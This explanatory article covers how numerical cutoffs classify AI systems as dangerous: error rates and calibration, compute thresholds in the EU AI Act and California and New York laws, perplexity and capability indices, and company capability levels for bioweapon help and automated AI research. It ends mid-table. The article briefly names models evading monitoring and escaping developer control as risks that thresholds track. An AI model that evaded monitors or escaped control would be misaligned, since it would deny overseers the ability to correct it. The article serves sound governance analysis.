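# How fixed cutoffs decide whether an AI system is judged dangerous

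## How a score becomes a yes or a no

Fixed cutoffs turn measurements of AI systems into decisions about them. Developers and regulators measure something on a continuous scale, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes or the amount of computation used to train it, and treat the model differently if the number is above a cutoff. A model above the cutoff may need extra safeguards before its developer releases it. Safety filters apply cutoffs to individual replies, and may block a reply that scores too high. If the cutoff is 50% of the hacking tasks, a model that completes 51% counts as dangerous and one that completes 49% does not, even though the two are nearly alike.

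The *score* is the number that a test, grader or classifier produces. The *cutoff* is the fixed number at which the outcome changes, and the *verdict* is the yes or no that results from comparing the score with the cutoff. Most of the theory about choosing cutoffs comes from medicine and statistics, where people have argued about them for decades.

### Two kinds of error

In an invented example, a grader scores ten chatbot replies from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that look more harmful. Human reviewers then determine which ones are actually harmful.

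| What the reviewers found | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful (4 replies) | 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Harmless (6 replies) | 0.70, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |

The system flags every reply that scores at or above the cutoff. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless replies that it flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful replies that it misses. No cutoff brings both rates to zero here, because one harmless reply scored 0.70 and one harmful reply scored 0.30.

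| Cutoff | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 0.15 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The grader is the same in every row, so a reader learns very little from an error rate quoted without its cutoff. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about medical papers in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*.

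The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every cutoff. It plots the true positive rate (the share of harmful cases that the system catches) against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. In the invented data, the harmful case scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the area is 0.875.

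The curve depends only on how the grader ranks the cases. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the danger with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the area under the curve unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise women at extremely high risk against the surgery they need.

So a cutoff on a probability scale makes sense only if the scores are also *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. The crudest check is to compare the average score with the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases among all cases before any test. The ten scores above average 0.42, and the base rate is 0.40. Scores can lose their calibration when the base rate changes. If the same grader were used on a product where one reply in a thousand is harmful, its scores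 would be far too high. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for correcting them, assuming that harmful and harmless replies each look the same as before.

### The cutoff that costs least

With calibrated scores, the best cutoff follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the reply does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

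p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The system should then flag all ten replies, even the one that scored 0.02. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, letting that reply through would do 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units on average, and flagging it would do 0.98. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5.

Many systems use a cutoff of 0.5 even though no one has decided that the two kinds of error are equally serious. Elkan pointed out that standard learning methods, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use 0.5. The software library scikit-learn has the same default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, written by the library's developers, describes it as "most likely not optimal". Their example uses records of 1,000 borrowers, where accepting a bad credit risk costs five times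 as much as turning away a good one. At 0.5, the errors on the test data cost 232 units. The developers then searched the training data for the cutoff with the lowest cost and found 0.02, which reduced the cost to 134. The formula gives a cutoff of 1/6, about 0.17. The large difference suggests that the model's scores were poorly calibrated or that the sample was too small to identify the best cutoff reliably.

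The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the trade-off a cutoff implies. Anyone who sets a cutoff t on calibrated scores is acting as if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors often recommend a 10% cutoff for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer they treat. In discussions described by Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians from several countries considered cutoffs from 5% to 40% acceptable, or from 19 false alarms per detected cancer down to 1.5.

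Wynants and colleagues calculated a cutoff from estimated harms. They assumed that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer was caught and 5% of women who had a needless operation. Catching a cancer therefore lowers the risk by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, while a false alarm raises it by 5, so the cutoff is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. In their data, ADNEX missed 2% of cancers at that cutoff and flagged 39% of benign tumours. At a 50% cutoff, it missed 24% of cancers and flagged 10% of benign tumours. Because nobody knows these harms exactly, they advise researchers to report results at several cutoffs, for instance with a decision curve, which plots net benefit across a range of cutoffs.

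All of this assumes that the score is a probability of something bad. Answering 60% of the questions on a virology test correctly does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of causing harm, and nobody can use a ratio of costs to set a cutoff on that test until someone has linked its scores to probabilities of harm.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Critics of a cutoff usually call it arbitrary, a word that covers three different complaints.

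The evidence rarely singles out one exact cutoff on a smooth scale. Nothing in the ovarian cancer data, for example, favours 10% over 12%. This does not show that the cutoff is in the wrong place. Weighing the harms of missed cases against those of false alarms may still rule out most of the alternatives, as it rules out 50% for a cancer test.

Another complaint is that the cutoff is only a convention, but conventions can be defended. Doctors call people overweight above a body mass index of 25, and particle physicists claim a discovery at "5 sigma", a result that chance alone would produce about three times in ten million. In both cases people needed a common number, and the physicists' strictness suits a field in which false discoveries do a lot of harm. Even when a convention is poor, its users can give reasons for it and change it openly.

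The serious charge against a cutoff is that somebody chose or changed it after seeing the results. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, criticised a group of cancer researchers for deriving their cutoff from the same data they were analysing. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) reports that when no effect exists, a researcher who tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one with the most impressive result will still find an effect 25% to 50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

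Such cutoffs also vary from sample to sample. Royston and colleagues randomly split the records of 207 patients with a liver disease in half 50 times, and looked in each half for the "optimal" age at which to divide young from old. In 41 of the 50 splits, the cutoff was near 52 in one half and near 65 in the other, so a 60-year-old patient would count as old under one cutoff and young under the other.

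The ten invented replies also show that the cutoff that works best in hindsight can do much worse on new replies. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 99. On the original ten replies, a cutoff of 0.25 misses nothing and raises two false alarms, for a total penalty of 2, while flagging everything gives a penalty of 6. But if the scores are calibrated, some new replies that score 0.20 or 0.10 will be harmful, and the cutoff will miss them. On new replies with the same ten scores, the average total penalty would be about 39 with the cutoff of 0.25 and about 6 with everything flagged.

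### What is lost at the line

Even a cutoff chosen honestly and in advance loses information. It makes people just above and just below it look very different when they are very similar (Altman and Royston, 2006, *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*), and it hides differences within each group. For a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, splitting the sample at its middle value weakens a statistical analysis about as much as discarding a third of the data.

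Results also become hard to compare when studies use different cutoffs. Royston and colleagues cite a review of breast cancer studies that found 19 different cutoffs for a single tumour marker, the percentage of cells that are copying their DNA. The supposedly optimal cutoffs alone ranged from 6.7% to 15%, so a tumour at 10% could count as high in one study and low in another. Researchers have continued to divide continuous measurements into categories despite warnings against it. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review of 118 studies, found that 67 did this with at least one measurement, and 56 of those 67 gave no reason.

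In hospitals, reducing a score to a yes or a no may harm patients. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) compares deaths in intensive care with levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In two standard risk calculators, the score jumps when creatinine reaches 3.5 milligrams per decilitre. The risk of death should keep rising above that level, but in the records it peaked there and then fell, probably because patients above the cutoff got more aggressive treatment. The use of a form of dialysis did rise as the risk fell. Patients somewhat below the cutoff might have benefited from more aggressive treatment too. Because the patients also differed in many other ways, this pattern is a reason to investigate the cutoff but doesn't prove that it caused any deaths.

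### The dispute over 0.05

A well-known cutoff in science is p = 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Here the p-value is the score, 0.05 is the cutoff, and "statistically significant" is the verdict.

Some critics want to keep a fixed cutoff but make it stricter. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) concedes that any particular threshold is arbitrary and proposes lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Suppose researchers test ten nonexistent effects for every real one, roughly the ratio that replication projects suggest for psychology. Then at least a third of significant findings at 0.05 will be false, however large the studies; at 0.005 the minimum falls to 5%. Studies would need samples about 70% larger to keep the same chance of detecting a real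 effect. For trials of treatments for chronic sinus inflammation, *Potential effects of lowering the threshold of statistical significance* reports that 46% of significant main results would be reclassified as "suggestive" under the stricter cutoff.

Others want to abolish the yes-or-no judgement. *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019), which had more than 800 signatories, called for an end to sorting results into significant and non-significant. Ioannidis (2019) replied in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*. He argued that a drug regulator either licenses a drug or does not, and that researchers have so much freedom in analysing data that only a rule fixed beforehand restrains them. An investigator who gets p = 0.09 now has to manipulate the analysis to get below 0.05 or talk up a "trend", he said,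 but without a cutoff could claim any result as important. Ioannidis nonetheless called 0.05 itself a weak and easily abused filter.

Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues replied in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* (2019) that the filter makes matters worse. P-values vary a great deal from one sample to the next, and splitting them at a cutoff makes them noisier. Publishing only the results that pass also fills journals with exaggerated effects. For decisions that have to be made, as in a clinic, they recommend weighing the costs, benefits and likelihoods of all the outcomes without using arbitrary p-value cutoffs.

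The two camps disagree less about using cutoffs to make decisions than about using them to report science. Ioannidis accepts that consequences often matter more than the statistics, and wants researchers to build them into the rule before the study starts. The campaigners say in their *Nature* comment that p-values may serve as a criterion in specialised tasks such as checking whether a factory meets a quality standard. Holding back an AI model is more like licensing a drug or rejecting a faulty batch than publishing a finding, so the arguments against a verdict in a journal article apply only partly. The objection that still applies is that the cutoff should reflect the consequences of errors.

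### Why people draw lines anyway

Most actions are all or nothing, such as operating on a patient or releasing a model. Despite their criticism of cutoffs, Royston and colleagues agree that clinics need to sort patients into two classes. They advise keeping every measurement continuous until the end, combining the measurements into one risk score, and applying a cutoff only to that score. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer to give patients a continuous risk, but they accept fixed risk groups in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate.

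A fixed cutoff also lets outsiders check a decision, which even a careful case-by-case judgement does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that setting levels in advance creates accountability and makes outside oversight easier, and that without them decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc". This works only if people can tell when a model has reached a level, and the Forum lists how to determine that among its open questions.

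## Numbers written into law: training compute, deaths and dollars

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, to decide whether the model needs special oversight. A developer can work out this number before anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

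California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold and no such flexibility. It applies to "frontier models", which the National Law Review explains are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone releasing a frontier model must publish a transparency report about it. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Legislators added it to avoid overburdening small startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and at that stage the figure was $100 million.

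New York's RAISE Act now follows California's figures. An earlier version also used training costs, with cutoffs of about $100 million and, for some smaller models, $5 million. A Michigan bill described in the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* does not use compute. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

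| Law | Compute cutoff | Revenue test | Harm figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |

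### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The two states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control.

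The thresholds apply to single incidents, so ten incidents with 40 victims each do not qualify. The first version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 people.

The definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. One company might treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident as "material" while another dismisses it, and anyone who uses the figures in a risk model has to supply the probability. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill also prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. Only developers above the compute threshold have to write this explanation, which must cover risks of harm on the scale set by the definition.

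### How to count the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to then adjust each parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the count includes only those.

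Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this in three months if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from graded attempts. The model generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and trains on all of them, which takes six more. An earlier model of the same size had also generated 12 trillion of the original 30 trillion training tokens as synthetic data, again using two operations per parameter per token.

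| What the company counts | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model is a frontier model only if the compute used to generate synthetic data, shown in the last row, counts toward the total. California's definition expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run, but does not mention synthetic data. The introductory notes to the EU Act include it. Whether the model qualifies therefore depends on how a lawyer reads "trained".

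Another problem is that the operation count depends on numerical precision. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Many run 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, yet each counts as one operation under California's definition. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same three months and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

### Strong models below the line

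The best evidence against compute as a measure of danger comes from Anthropic, a company the laws are meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

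According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, these models are not frontier models under California's law, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish transparency reports on them. The law would still apply to any larger Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the cutoff. Kaplan's statement is less informative about the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations, since a model can be under 10^26 and still several times over 10^25.

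The problem is likely to get worse as algorithms improve. Nesov guesses that training Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which would not exceed the legal cutoff.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working paper by Caputo (2025), warned that frontier AI laws are largely based on the assumption that models become more capable through more pretraining. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Computation used to answer users' questions does not count as training, however much it improves the answers.

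A fixed cutoff can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will be able to cross 10^26, including some well behind the leaders. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as a risk of "scope creep". The cutoff could then miss efficient models at the frontier while covering weaker ones that used more compute.

### What compute still has going for it

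Once a developer has chosen its model size and training data, it can estimate the total training compute before training starts, so it knows which duties to prepare for. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

Training compute is also harder to argue about than whether a model is dangerous, although the synthetic data example shows that people can still disagree about it. Outsiders find it difficult to check. Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations but, after reading the post, concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. Regulators would need access to a company's records to make much better estimates.

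The strongest defence of compute thresholds is that they were meant only as a first filter. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that view, a model that crosses the threshold deserves a closer look, and if it is harmless, its developer has done some unnecessary paperwork.

But if false alarms do so little harm, the cutoff should be low. Going by Kaplan's figures, California's cutoff seems too high for a first filter, at least for Claude. The EU's lower cutoff and its power to designate smaller models are better suited to that purpose.

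### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

Late in 2026, the leading companies began discussing measuring what training produces instead of what goes into it. They were looking for a shared way to pace AI development, and their proposals are voluntary.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 40% would have about 0.92.

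Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what those capabilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

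A measure like this would reflect the better algorithms that a count of operations misses. It also shows how soon models might pass a limit. OpenAI published results for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model would take about eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change may partly be an artifact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

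Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of objections. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces figures from the post that compare loss with a capability index, on which higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
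| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3 would have stayed within it despite scoring 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that they could shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it.

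Comparing companies is difficult too, because they split text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is about 1.39. If another company's model gives the word the same probability but splits it into two tokens, its average loss per token is half that, about 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Claude uses more tokens per word, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the cutoff than they are. Measuring loss per character would fix this, though the companies would still need a common test. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

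### Capability indices and other replacements

A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic has built its own. The method, item response theory, comes from school examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so passing a hard test raises a model's estimated ability more than passing an easy one. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method works even when models have taken different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

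The main advantage of a capability index over perplexity is that it reflects gains from reinforcement learning. But it depends on which tests it includes, and it needs enough hard ones for the strongest models. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*. A law that set a cutoff of "150 on a capability index" without saying which index would therefore be ambiguous.

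The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. A cutoff at 155 would fall inside that range, so the data could not show whether the model was above or below it.

Other proposals apply to the whole company. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and limit the share used to make models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. This would cover many small experiments that a limit on single training runs misses, but someone would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research.

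California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. The criteria on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two. Perplexity and capability indices describe models better, but developers can only forecast them before training, and neither yet has a common test that outsiders could use to check every company's result.

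## How companies define the levels that trigger safeguards

An AI company's safety framework describes in words a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company plans to have once a model reaches that level. This level is called a *capability threshold*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

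### The current thresholds

OpenAI defines its levels in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), and Google DeepMind defines its levels in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological") come from Anthropic's reports on individual models.

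| Company | Level | Ability or risk | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Significant risk, but below the critical level | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
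| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | The most serious threats | The strictest governance and safeguards |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stands in for the rare expertise needed to develop novel weapons | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
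| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Replaces the company's research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |

OpenAI applies its two levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are far above California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning.

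Google DeepMind used to have only critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, reports that the company has added tracked levels, which trigger a lighter process earlier. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. With both kinds of level, a misplaced cutoff does less harm, because a model just below the critical level still gets some attention.

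### What the companies promise to do

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

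Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

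Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must also get outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. Rewording this one threshold can therefore postpone several duties.

OpenAI also says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

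### Ability and added harm

CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind has put more weight on consequences. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reached the critical level for weapons of mass destruction if it gave attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

A model can exceed a threshold based on ability but fall below one based on added harm. For example, a new model might be able to coach a novice through making a known weapon, but releasing it would add little harm if a free model already does this equally well.

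Added harm also depends on the baseline it is measured against. If each year's model makes a dangerous task 1.5 times as easy as the previous year's model did, no release looks alarming compared with its predecessor. But four releases together make the task about five times as easy (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). Companies can avoid this problem by fixing the baseline. OpenAI measures help with known biological threats against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, in a footnote to its CB-2 threshold, suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

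Under its policy, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

### From a sentence to a number

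Nobody can test directly whether a model "functionally substitutes" for a rare expert. Developers use *indicators*, tests whose scores they take as evidence that a model may have reached a threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic reports its tests of that model, shows how the company gets from the CB-2 threshold to its indicators:

1. **Threat scenario.** A team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities wants to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.
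2. **Bottleneck.** The team lacks a world-leading specialist, and there may be only a few hundred in the world. A model that could do the specialist's job would remove the barrier.
3. **Indicator.** Testers choose safer tasks that call for similar skills. In one, the model designs RNA sequences. In another, it predicts whether altered virus shells will still package their contents. Experts also work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4.
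4. **Cutoff.** Someone decides which result would count as evidence that the model can replace the specialist.

The expert ratings match the threshold's wording most closely. A rating of 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The RNA test is more objective but measures the threat less directly, because designing sequences is only a small part of developing a weapon. A model could do very well on it and still be unable to guide a team through production.

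A mistake early in this reasoning carries through to the end. For example, if attackers mostly fail for some reason other than a lack of elite expertise, even a perfect test of elite expertise will miss the danger. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that AI standing in for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

Some indicators have no numerical cutoff. Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. If the generalists do as well as the specialists, the model has presumably supplied the missing expertise. This comparison comes close to testing for the CB-2 threshold, but with only two specialist teams,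 one unusually good or bad team could change the result.

### Where the cutoffs come from

A company can set a cutoff at the average score of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of Anthropic's indicators for CB-1, contains questions about laboratory virology, many of them with images. Its developers reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22%. This kind of cutoff is easy to explain to outsiders, because a model that exceeds it has outscored the typical expert on those questions. But a high score may not mean that a model can guide someone through laboratory work, and virologists may be able to do that work despite getting most of the questions wrong.

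Developers can also set a cutoff at a percentile of human participants' scores. For the RNA test, Anthropic has results from 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Even the median of this group is a demanding standard. A cutoff at the top tenth would be closer to "world-leading", but it would depend on the scores of about six people.

Companies often choose round figures when they have no human score to use as the cutoff. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a test called CoBench, built from problems its staff had already solved. The score is the share of problems whose root cause the model can find. According to thezvi, the company thinks a score of 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff. That figure is a judgement, and it depends on which problems are in the test.

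Anthropic removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Suppose the full set had 200 problems and Mythos Preview reliably solved 100 of them. A new model that solves those 100 and 63 of the other 100 would score 81.5% on the full set but 63% on the filtered one. A cutoff of 85% on the filtered set would correspond to 92.5% on the full set.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as able to replace the research staff only if it can do so "at competitive costs", which the company defines as within a factor of five. The company does not explain why it chose five.

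Companies usually express their cutoffs for AI research as multiples. Anthropic's cutoff is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its policy's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means making that gain in one year.

Reaching this level takes more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. If automated research improves algorithms but the supply of computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach the required 81-fold total gain (3 × 27 = 81). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would produce a total gain of only 27-fold (3 × 9 = 27), which is one and a half normal years of overall progress.

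Anthropic chose a doubling because it gives an early warning. In passages of the August report that thezvi quotes, the company describes the most acute danger as a gain of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. An 81-fold gain is well below that.

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is much higher by this measure. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, going five times as fast would mean a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, which is inside the range that Anthropic considers most dangerous. OpenAI's High level gives an earlier warning. A model reaches it when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

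Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. The same revision replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new approach is more flexible but gives outsiders less to check the company against.

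None of these methods starts from how much risk is acceptable. A December 2025 audit of company frameworks scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can work out what score on a virology test would mean too much risk. Even Anthropic's overall ratings, such as "low" and "very low", have no strict definition that thezvi could find.

### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in 2026

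Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, after rewriting it as version 3.0. Three of these revisions reworded a threshold.

| Version | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
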